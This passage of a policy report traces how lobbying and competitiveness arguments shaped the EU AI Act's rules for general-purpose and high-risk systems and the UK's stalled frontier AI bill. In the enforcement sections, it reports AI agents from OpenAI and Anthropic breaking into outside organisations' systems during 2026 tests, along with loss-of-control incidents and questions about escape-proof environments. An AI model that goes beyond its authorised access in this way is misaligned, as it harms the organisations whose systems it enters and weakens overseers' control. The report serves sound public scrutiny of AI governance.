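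A parliamentary official told Euractiv that the paper was "a declaration of war". Ten days later, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that a weakened or failed Act would be "a historic failure". Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), which reports the letter, also disputes the governments' position on economic grounds, arguing that if developers had no duties, the cost of compliance and liability would pass to the thousands of small firms and public agencies that build on their models. *A law for foundation models*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, likewise presented regulation as a way to make competition fairer.

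This is a good objection to the non-paper. Many more European companies use general-purpose models than develop them, and a small customer cannot inspect the training data or test the model as its developer can. A rule can therefore burden a developer such as Mistral and still help European industry as a whole.

### What the final articles require

In December 2023, after a 36-hour session, negotiators agreed on two levels of obligations. Under Article 53, developers of all general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models from theft and attack.

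A model falls into the systemic-risk group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, so Article 51 uses computing power as a stand-in. It presumes that a model has them if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A common rule of thumb for language models estimates training compute from two numbers:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

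Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. Training one with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

The Act allows for the presumption to be wrong in either direction. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, but may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example based on its abilities or number of users, and can change the threshold as technology improves. Article 28b of the Parliament's text had no threshold, so 10^25 FLOP is a large concession by comparison. It is still stricter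 than the threshold California later chose for SB 53, which is ten times higher at 10^26.

The table compares the Parliament's duties with the final ones. The last column gives the change relative to the Parliament's text.

| Subject | Article 28b, June 2023 | Final Act | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with safety duties | All foundation models, including open-source ones | Only models with systemic risk | Weakened |
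| Assessing and reducing risk | Foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law | Systemic risks at EU level | Weakened |
| Independent experts | An example of an appropriate method | Not among the duties | Removed |
| Training data | Use only data with suitable governance and bias checks | Describe the data and any bias checks in documentation | Weakened |
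| Energy | Design the model to reduce consumption | Document known or estimated consumption | Weakened |
| Technical documentation | All foundation models | Exemption for most open-source models | Weakened |
| Quality management system | Required | Not required | Removed |
| Safeguards against illegal output | Required for generative models | No general duty | Removed |
| Public summary of training data | Copyrighted material, for generative models | All training content, for all general-purpose models | Strengthened |
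| Serious incidents | No duty in Article 28b | Report them, for models with systemic risk | Strengthened |
| Maximum fine for developers | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Strengthened |

For models below the systemic-risk threshold, negotiators mostly replaced duties to act with duties to disclose. A developer no longer has to choose unbiased data or design an efficient model, but must describe the data and the energy use. Negotiators kept the duties to act for the most capable models, but made them rely more on the developer's own tests.

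The October plan had already reserved the strictest duties for the most capable models, so comparing only the Parliament's text with the final Act would overstate the non-paper's effect. The change between October and December was the removal of vetting by independent auditors. Microsoft and the US government had both tried to loosen the language on independent experts, and the three governments opposed any legal duties for models. Competitiveness is a plausible reason for the removal, but so are ordinary objections to cost and to showing outsiders how a model works.

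The evidence that competitiveness arguments shaped these rules is strongest for the use of a code. Habeck gave competitiveness as a reason for lighter rules, his government and two others then asked for a code, and Article 56 provides for one. That is close to a documented link between the argument and the final text. However, the governments wanted the code to replace the law, whereas the Act lets developers use it to show that they obey the law.

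Open-source developers gained a partial exemption. If a developer publishes a model freely, including its parameters, and the model poses no systemic risk, Article 53 exempts the developer from preparing technical documentation and giving information to other companies. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Stability AI, a British-based developer, had warned in *Grassroots innovation in open models* that heavy rules could stifle collaborative research. Mistral, which had released models openly, also stood to gain. The exemption matches what open-source developers wanted, so a link between the two is plausible.

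The governments lost on their main point, since the duties are binding and the Commission can fine a developer for a single intentional or negligent breach. American companies also failed to get the copyright summary removed, and it now covers more models and more data than in the Parliament's version. In one respect, the non-paper proposed more public disclosure than the Act requires. It called for developers to publish their model cards, while most of the documentation under Article 53 goes only to regulators and business customers.

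Both start-ups were content with the final Act. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called it "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's, Jonas Andrulis, credited "significant improvements on the finish line". Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that only GPT-4 met the compute threshold, which would explain their relief. By then Mistral had announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment and the use of Microsoft's servers. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The deal weakened the claim that lighter rules would give Europe an AI industry independent of American companies, though it does not prove that Mistral had lobbied for Microsoft.

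### The code of practice

Article 55 does not specify which systemic risks a developer must study or who should test the model. Those details went into the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of the code, and more than 1,000 participants joined the feedback process, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. Companies renewed the competitiveness argument. In a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta called the second draft, from December 2024, "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to innovation in the EU. The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code, according to Kroet's *Big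 Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025).

The drafts moved in different directions on the two most disputed points.

| | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that signatories must always assess | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | The same four as in March |
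| Other systemic risks | Signatories consider further risks | A list for possible consideration, including risks to fundamental rights | Signatories must run a process to identify them |
| Outside assessment | Independent expert testing before release, with most terms left open | Expected before release, with exceptions | Evaluation by qualified outsiders before release, with two exceptions |

By the third draft, which came three months after the one Meta attacked, large-scale discrimination was no longer on the compulsory list. The timing makes a link to industry pressure plausible. But the Act's definition of systemic risk could also explain the removal, because it covers only risks specific to the most capable models, and a far weaker model can discriminate in hiring or lending. The high-risk rules were supposed to deal with such uses. Whatever the reason, a developer now decides through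 its own analysis whether discrimination by its model is a systemic risk.

The final code kept outside assessment despite the same lobbying. A developer must involve outside evaluators unless the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. The code therefore restored some of what negotiators had left out of Article 55, in firmer wording than Article 28b's "such as". A developer could abuse the second exception by searching half-heartedly, so the requirement's value depends on how closely the Commission checks.

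Most leading developers had signed the code by the time the Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint* (2026) presents the company as the first US-based developer to sign it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The companies that had lobbied against Article 28b thus mostly accepted its successor. This suggests that they did not expect to lose their lead by complying, although refusing would have exposed them to closer questions from the Commission.

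### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not punish anyone under these articles for the first year. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that it planned to rely on warnings from an independent scientific panel in the meantime. The delay only loosely resembles the non-paper's request for no initial sanctions, because the three governments had wanted penalties to depend on repeated misconduct, while the Act set a date for them to begin. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone the Commission's powers over model developers.

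Those powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how developers must give access to their models and how they can respond to preliminary findings. The staff for this work is small, with 40 people working on AI safety according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

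The Commission used the powers within weeks. By early September it had asked selected, unnamed developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In the most serious cases, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during tests that summer, and Anthropic's models gained access to those of three outside organisations during theirs.

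Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *'AI must remain under human direction'*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered external evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether a model runs in an environment it cannot break out of. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents of loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

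On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If the cases go ahead, they will be the first under the Act's rules for general-purpose models and will rest on the binding duties and fines that France, Germany and Italy tried to keep out of the law.

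The companies have a serious defence because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Stanciuc reports that legal experts doubted that the Act covered the two incidents, since both happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

Article 28b might not have settled the matter. It required developers to reduce risks "prior and throughout development", but only for models they went on to release. Microsoft had asked in 2023 for an explicit exemption for models not on the market. The final Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the research exemption, and the Commission could argue that this phrase covers an agent inside another company's live systems. The companies could answer that it refers to planned trials, and that nobody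 had planned these break-ins.

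## How the EU's high-risk rules were narrowed and then postponed

The high-risk rules were the core of the AI Act from the first draft, which had no duties for general-purpose models. EU lawmakers have loosened the high-risk rules twice. Before adopting the Act, they exempted systems that have little influence on decisions. In 2026 they postponed the duties for the remaining systems, less than a week before many were due to start.

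### From a fixed list to a filter

Annex III of the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) listed sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment and policing. Any system intended for a listed use was high-risk, however small its part in the decision. Software that deleted duplicate job applications could have needed the same risk management, documentation and human oversight as software that chose whom to interview.

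The Council, the Parliament and the Commission each responded with a filter. The Council's December 2022 version exempted a system if its output was "purely accessory" to a decision and therefore unlikely to create a significant risk. The Council left the Commission to define "purely accessory" later.

The Parliament's version of June 2023 made a listed system high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A company that thought its system posed no such risk had to send its reasons to a national authority, which had three months to object. A company that misclassified its system and put it on the market before the three months were up could be fined.

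During the trilogue that autumn, the Commission drafted a list of specific conditions for exemption. The Parliament's legal service warned that the draft filter conflicted with legal certainty, but negotiators kept the approach. They dropped the three-month review, so the final text has a weaker check on companies' judgement than the version the Parliament had adopted.

Competitiveness is a plausible motive for the filter. Estimates of the Act's cost depend most on the share of systems that count as high-risk, so exempting some systems was an obvious way to reduce that cost. But the Council's stated aim was to avoid covering systems unlikely to do serious harm, and the Parliament added a filter while making other parts of the Act stricter. The 2021 list was too broad, and lawmakers might well have narrowed it even without concern about foreign rivals.

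### How Article 6(3) works

The final filter is in the European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the provision. The company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, called the provider, applies the filter itself:

1. It checks whether the system's intended purpose is on the Annex III list. If not, the filter is irrelevant.
2. It checks whether the system profiles people. If so, the system is always high-risk.
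3. It checks whether the system meets at least one of four conditions. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it, or prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.
4. If the system qualifies, the provider writes down its reasoning before putting the system on the market and registers it in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

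The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply these steps to recruitment. The table compares the results with a plain reading of the 2021 proposal, which covered systems intended for "recruitment or selection".

| What the tool does with job applications | 2021 proposal | Final Act, under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Puts information from CVs into a searchable database | High-risk | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
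| Checks a professional licence against an official register | High-risk | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Sorts degrees into standard categories without judging them | High-risk | May be exempt, as a preparatory task |
| Scores applicants' answers to decide who gets an interview | High-risk | High-risk |
| Ranks applicants, but lets a recruiter override the ranking | High-risk | High-risk |

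As the last row shows, adding a human reviewer does not make a system exempt, because the Commission looks at what the system is meant to do. A shortlist of five names influences the recruiter even if the recruiter is free to ignore it.

The profiling exception restricts the filter further by keeping systems that profile people under the high-risk rules. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work, so it includes predicting which applicants will do well in a job. The exception therefore keeps most of the systems that worried the Act's supporters under the high-risk rules, and the filter mainly removes clerical tools. The exception can also apply to systems that look harmless. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that checks past hiring decisions for inconsistencies would normally be exempt,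 but it remains high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

A provider cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into small parts. If several components, including AI agents that work together, jointly influence a decision about a person, the European Commission treats them as one system.

The main weakness is that nobody has to approve the provider's assessment before the product goes on sale. An authority can investigate later, and the Act allows fines for misclassifying a system to get around the rules. But the authority has to notice the product first. This is why the registration duty became important in the argument over the Omnibus.

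### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The 2021 proposal put most duties on providers and did not require a fundamental rights impact assessment. The Parliament added this requirement in June 2023. Before first using a high-risk system, the organisation deploying it would have had to identify who might be harmed, including vulnerable groups, and plan how to reduce the harm. If it could not find a way to do so, it would not have been allowed to use the system. Larger organisations would also have had to notify the national authority and, as far as possible, consult representatives of the people affected. The duty covered all listed systems except those for managing critical infrastructure.

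The final Article 27 applies to far fewer organisations. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or pricing life and health insurance. Deployers must still describe the risks, the human oversight and what they will do if something goes wrong, and must notify the authority of the results. They no longer have to consult the people affected, or forgo a system if they lack an adequate plan for it.

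A city council that uses AI to rank applicants for a clerical job therefore has to carry out the assessment, but a supermarket chain using the same software for the same kind of job does not, even though the applicants face the same risk of discrimination. This provision is weaker than the Parliament's text but stronger than the 2021 proposal.

The link to competitiveness is at best plausible. A duty on every employer with a screening tool would have imposed costs on small firms, but it would also have overlapped with the impact assessments that data protection law already requires. The final article allowed for that overlap, and the Omnibus went a little further by letting deployers copy or cross-reference relevant parts of a data protection assessment. It did not change who has to do an assessment under the article.

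### The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

The AI Act sets rules for companies but does not give an injured person a right to compensation. In September 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims sue under national law. Under the directive, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. In some cases, it could also have presumed that the company's fault caused the AI system's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise. Without such measures, a rejected job applicant has little chance of showing why an algorithm gave them a low score.

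In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, and it did so that October. Its official reason was that it saw no prospect of agreement between the Parliament and the Council. Also in February, Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, presented the EU's lighter approach to technology rules as a way to encourage investment and denied that it was a response to American pressure. Her remarks suggest, beyond the timing, that competitiveness may have played a part in the withdrawal, though the stalled negotiation was a sufficient reason to drop the bill.

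Axel Voss, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the directive, strongly opposed its withdrawal and argued that it would benefit large technology companies. He had earlier warned that the AI Act's quality management duty would burden start-ups. The two positions are compatible because a duty to set up a management system costs every company money from the start, while a liability rule costs a careful company little until something goes wrong.

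Victims still have the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and which EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but it would not help someone who lost only the chance of a job.

### The campaign for a pause

In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to ask for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. The companies included Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, whose chief executive had called the final Act manageable. The executives said that unclear and overlapping regulation endangered European industry's ability to use AI at the scale that global competition required.

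A Commission spokesperson replied that there would be no pause, and the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August. By November, however, the Commission had decided to delay the high-risk rules. France and Germany jointly called for a twelve-month delay on 18 November, and the Commission published its proposal the next day.

Competitiveness concerns could explain this sequence, but so could administrative delay, since it became clear during those months that the technical standards would not be ready in time. Colorado's lawmakers had also postponed their law on high-risk systems that summer, though they were not waiting for European standards.

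### From proposal to final text

According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission initially proposed that the duties start after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, rather than on fixed new dates. The duties would have started six months after confirmation for the uses listed in Annex III and twelve months after for AI in regulated products. If confirmation never came, they would have started on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

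The Council and the Parliament both rejected this mechanism in March 2026 because they preferred fixed dates. They adopted the latest start dates the proposal allowed. Companies can now plan more easily, but the duties will not start early even if the standards are finished early. On this point, the final text is slightly more lenient than the proposal.

The April talks failed over a different issue, the Parliament's proposal to move all the EU product-safety laws listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B. Products covered by Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. For those in Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and product law has to supply the remaining requirements. The move would have taken medical devices, toys and lifts out of most of the Act.

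In May, negotiators agreed to move only machinery. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to machinery law by August 2028. For the other products, it has until August 2027 to identify where product law already offers at least equal protection, so that companies don't have to meet the same requirement twice.

The European Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council followed on 29 June, and the regulation took effect on 27 July. Without a deal, the main duties for listed uses would have applied from 2 August, and companies would have had to comply without standards. That deadline put pressure on anyone who wanted to keep negotiating.

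The table traces the main clauses from the Commission's proposal through to the final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The last column compares the final text with the 2024 AI Act.

| Subject | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final text, July 2026 | Change from the 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for listed uses, originally due August 2026 | Start after standards are ready, by December 2027 at the latest | Start on 2 December 2027 | Postponed |
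| Duties for AI in regulated products, originally due August 2027 | Start after standards are ready, by August 2028 at the latest | Start on 2 August 2028 | Postponed |
| Registering systems exempt under Article 6(3) | No registration | Registration with less information | Weakened |
| Staff training in AI | No binding duty on companies | Companies must support training, but need not guarantee a result | Weakened |
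| Mid-sized companies | Some of the relief that small firms receive | Much the same as proposed | Weakened |
| AI Office's sole authority over AI products | Products built on the same company's model; large platforms and search engines | Also products built on a model from the same corporate group | Strengthened |
| Marking AI-generated content from systems already on sale | Six extra months | Four extra months | Postponed |
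| Sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | No new ban | Two new bans | Strengthened |

The Council and the Parliament made the proposal stricter in several places. Cooley reports that they rejected the plan to end registration of exempt systems. They also allowed companies to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, only when "strictly necessary" for detecting bias. The Commission had wanted a looser test.

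The compromise on registration still removed useful information, because providers no longer have to enter a short summary of why their system is exempt or list the countries where they sell it. A journalist or a rejected applicant can see which of the four conditions a provider relies on, but not how the provider justified it. The Parliament's 2023 text would have required a regulator to review that justification. The 2024 Act replaced the review with a public summary, and the Omnibus deleted the summary. Cost was a poor reason for this change, since even dropping registration entirely would have saved companies very little.

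A competitiveness argument more clearly affected the rules on staff training. The 2024 Act required companies to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient "AI literacy". The Commission wanted to replace this duty with encouragement from governments. The Parliament kept a duty on companies but worded it so weakly that a short course would probably satisfy it. In the regulation's preamble, the European Parliament and Council explain that the old duty was an extra burden, "particularly for smaller enterprises". This is the competitiveness argument applied to small firms, and its link to the change in the text is therefore documented. Because companies still have a duty, much of the saving the Commission promised from ending it may not materialise.

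The EU also eased the rules for mid-sized companies. Orrick describes these as companies that are too large to count as small or medium-sized but have fewer than 750 employees and either an annual turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. They can use simpler documentation forms, and their maximum fine for most breaches is now the smaller of two limits, a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover. A company with a turnover of €100 million that broke the high-risk rules previously faced a fine of up to €15 million. Its maximum is now 3% of turnover, or €3 million. The larger of the two limits still applies to banned practices.

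The Omnibus also lets more small firms set up a simplified quality management system, which the 2024 Act had allowed only for the very smallest. This responds to the best-supported complaint about the Act's cost. The European Parliament and Council present the change as a way to help "more innovators" comply. The savings will depend on guidelines the Commission has yet to write.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that already supervises general-purpose models, can now inspect company premises, make a company's promises legally binding and impose daily penalties on companies that obstruct it. These powers cover products such as a chatbot built by the company that trained the underlying model. National authorities keep control in some areas, including policing and banking. Large American developers will mostly deal with one regulator instead of 27, which should make compliance simpler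 and enforcement harder to avoid. The regulation promises the office adequate resources but provides no money.

The new bans apply from 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that create realistic sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, and systems that create child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if its system is meant to produce such material, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. A general image generator is therefore legal if it has adequate safeguards. The Commission had not proposed either ban. Negotiators added both while cutting other duties, which shows that a deregulatory bill can also add new rules when a harm is concrete and widely condemned.

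### Late standards or competitiveness?

The European Parliament and Council say they postponed the rules because preparations were late. They say standards, official guidance and national authorities were all behind schedule, and starting on time would have risked a significant increase in costs. This explanation stayed the same throughout the negotiations. *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a side-by-side table of the four negotiating texts, shows the same sentence about delayed standards in the Commission's proposal, the Parliament's and Council's positions, and the draft agreement.

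Standards matter because the Act's requirements are broad. For example, it requires a hiring tool to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy without specifying a test or a pass mark. European standards bodies are supposed to fill in such details, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty. In 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that deadline. The Commission also missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, and released only a draft in May.

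The treatment of general-purpose models supports this explanation. The companies' letter had also asked for a pause in the rules for those models, but a code of practice was available and the Commission refused. If competitiveness alone had decided the matter, those rules would have been obvious ones to delay, since they affect the developers Europe most wants to have.

Late standards explain only part of the postponement. It also covers duties that barely depend on standards, such as the fundamental rights impact assessment and the requirement that employers tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. Lawmakers could have let those duties start on time. They also removed the link between the starting date and the standards, the part of the Commission's proposal that best fitted the official explanation.

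The two explanations overlap, because missing standards make compliance more expensive and the companies argued that this cost would hurt them against foreign rivals. The wider simplification programme drew on the Draghi report's case for a more competitive Europe, which made the Commission more willing to accept a delay. It could instead have written its own temporary specifications, as the Act allows, or asked regulators to be lenient at first.

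The documented cause of the postponement is therefore the late standards, though competitiveness is a plausible cause of its length and breadth. Competitiveness appears only once in the regulation's preamble, in a passage about joint standards for companies covered by both the AI Act and product law. Preambles are written for the public and may leave out some motives, but lawmakers openly discussed burdens on business elsewhere in this one, so they had little reason to hide a competitiveness motive for the postponement.

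### Critics of the Omnibus

Business groups had wanted more. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) summarises Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, many of which found the EU's simplification drive too slow and complicated. A representative of the lobby group BusinessEurope said it was "drowning in the inertia" of technical talks. The interviews covered about a dozen simplification bills, so they are weak evidence about the AI Act specifically. Raposo, who considers the high-risk rules excessive, complains more specifically that the EU "only bought (itself) more time". That is largely right for a company that makes hiring tools, which has 16 more months but will then face nearly the same requirements as before.

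Digital-rights groups object that the changes go too far. Their strongest argument concerns systems that reach the market before the new dates. The high-risk rules do not apply to a system already on sale when they begin, unless its design later changes significantly. A vendor could launch a ranking tool in November 2027 and still sell new copies of the same version in 2029 without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but private employers' systems have no such deadline. The postponement therefore increases the number of products that may never have to comply. Most software changes often, however, so regulators will have to decide which updates count as significant.

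The standards could also be late again. The European Parliament and Council tell the Commission to have them and other support ready "in due time", but the new dates no longer depend on whether they are ready. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, companies will have to comply without them or lawmakers will have to pass another delay.

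## Why the United Kingdom put off a frontier AI law

The British government has never published a draft of its frontier AI bill, and its promises to legislate grew vaguer between 2024 and 2026. In December 2026 the business secretary publicly opposed compulsory testing, the main duty the bill would have created.

### Voluntary testing and the promise to make it binding

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, a formal statement of planned policy, called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The government asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, to AI in their own fields, but did not put the principles into law. Ministers argued that rigid legal requirements could hold back innovation. Because the policy matched this stated reason, competitiveness is a documented cause of the decision not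 to legislate in 2023.

The government relied on the developers of the most capable models to cooperate. At a summit at Bletchley Park that November, leading companies agreed that governments could test new models before release, and Britain created what is now the AI Security Institute to do the testing. In 2024, a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to get some companies' models for testing before release (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The MPs asked the next government to identify any developer that had refused.

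In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules, which would have dealt with such refusals. That November, Peter Kyle, the new government's technology secretary, said a bill would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into legal obligations. The Guardian reported that the planned bill was short and would have required companies to give the institute their large language models for testing. This was a fairly modest duty, since it fell short of requiring permission to release a model.

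### Two delays in 2025

Observers had expected the bill around the end of 2024. In February 2025, The Guardian reported that ministers were holding it back to stay in line with the Trump administration. The law firm Lewis Silkin wrote in March that the bill might not reach Parliament before the summer, "if at all".

Britain had also just joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration at an AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could inhibit innovation. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who had proposed his own AI bill, accused the government of "siding instead with the US and Big Tech".

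In June The Guardian reported a further delay of at least a year. It also reported that ministers had waited for Washington during the first delay because they worried that regulation might make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

Competitiveness is therefore a plausible but undocumented cause of the 2025 delays. The newspaper relied on unnamed people's accounts of ministers' thinking, and Holmes was an opposition politician inferring his opponents' motives. Britain also wanted a trade deal with the United States that spring, which gave it a reason to avoid irritating the US government regardless of what AI companies thought.

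It is also hard to see why the planned duty raised worries that Britain would become less attractive to AI companies. As with the EU's rules, moving abroad would not have freed a company from a duty that covered every model on sale in Britain. Ministers may have worried more about how investors would react to a law than about the burden of handing over a model.

### Copyright and a King's Speech without a bill

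Kyle now planned a "comprehensive" bill covering copyright as well as safety. This tied a measure aimed at a handful of developers to a much larger dispute over whether AI companies may train their models on books, music and images without permission.

The dispute was still unsettled in January 2026. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, two cabinet ministers, Liz Kendall and Lisa Nandy, admitted to a parliamentary committee that month that they had no workable way to make training data transparent and let rights holders opt out. The government planned to gather more evidence.

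The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill, according to Jones, though it included bills on cybersecurity, health data, policing and digital identity. The lack of a copyright policy is a good explanation for the absence of the wide AI bill, since ministers could hardly draft it without one. But it does not explain why they gave up the narrow AI bill, which did not depend on copyright.

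Later in 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and broke up the department responsible for both AI and cybersecurity. Pinsent Masons reported that AI went to a minister in the Cabinet Office and cybersecurity to the culture department. James Morris, who heads the cyber think tank CSBR, warned that the split could stall the cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. The government soon made that bill its main means of introducing AI rules.

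### Pressure to legislate

Break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 made the lack of a law harder to defend. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

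Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the law as "patchy and confused". It objected that developers could pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to prevent harm. A government spokesperson conceded that month that ministers should not assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).

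Narayan was less receptive. At Labour's autumn conference he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, a hypothetical AI beyond human control, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. The lawyer John Buyers replied that the copyright claim overstated English law (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit but is unlikely to commit a crime.

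Even if Narayan were right about copyright, his argument would not apply to models that companies build abroad and sell in Britain, which were the ones MPs were worried about. He was also arguing that a bill would be pointless, not that it would make Britain less competitive. His argument does suggest that copyright law deters frontier development in Britain more than a testing duty would.

On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own technology. Yet most of the measures in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) were tasks for the government. It would plan for serious incidents involving AI agents, explore ways to verify developers' claims, and extend a cyber-defence programme whose pilots had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments. Through this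 programme, the British state now depends on frontier models for part of its security, which is why ministers care about access to them.

A Cabinet Office press release from the same day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), quoted Narayan promising to "legislate wherever necessary". He also told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, but no law allowed him to enforce that request.

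### The amendment to the cybersecurity bill

Narayan's statement raised the possibility of new legal duties in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates security rules for essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. The bill was already far advanced. It completed its Commons stages on 16 June 2026, and a Lords committee examined it in early September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025).

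The government tabled its AI amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to help the government understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith, who opposes the amendment, describes a much broader measure that would let ministers inspect AI companies, test their systems, require developers to run tests and sanction those that did not comply.

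The two descriptions are compatible, because a government can use broad powers for a limited purpose. The powers could apply to a foreign developer if an energy company or data centre used its model. According to Smith, both the model and its developer could then fall under the bill as a "critical supplier". But a regulator has to designate a company as a critical supplier first, so a hospital's use of a chatbot would not automatically bring the chatbot's developer under the bill.

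When Smith wrote on 24 October, the amendment was still a proposal that both houses had to agree to. Smith expected the following Monday to be the only real chance to scrutinise it. Passing the bill would not give AI companies detailed rules to follow, because the government planned to consult industry and set those out in secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers in an act. Companies will therefore have another chance to narrow the rules, in a process that attracts less attention than a bill.

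One MP had wanted a more drastic power. *Alex Sobel's amendment* proposed that regulations could let the government order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems inside them, in an emergency.

### The committee's ten gaps

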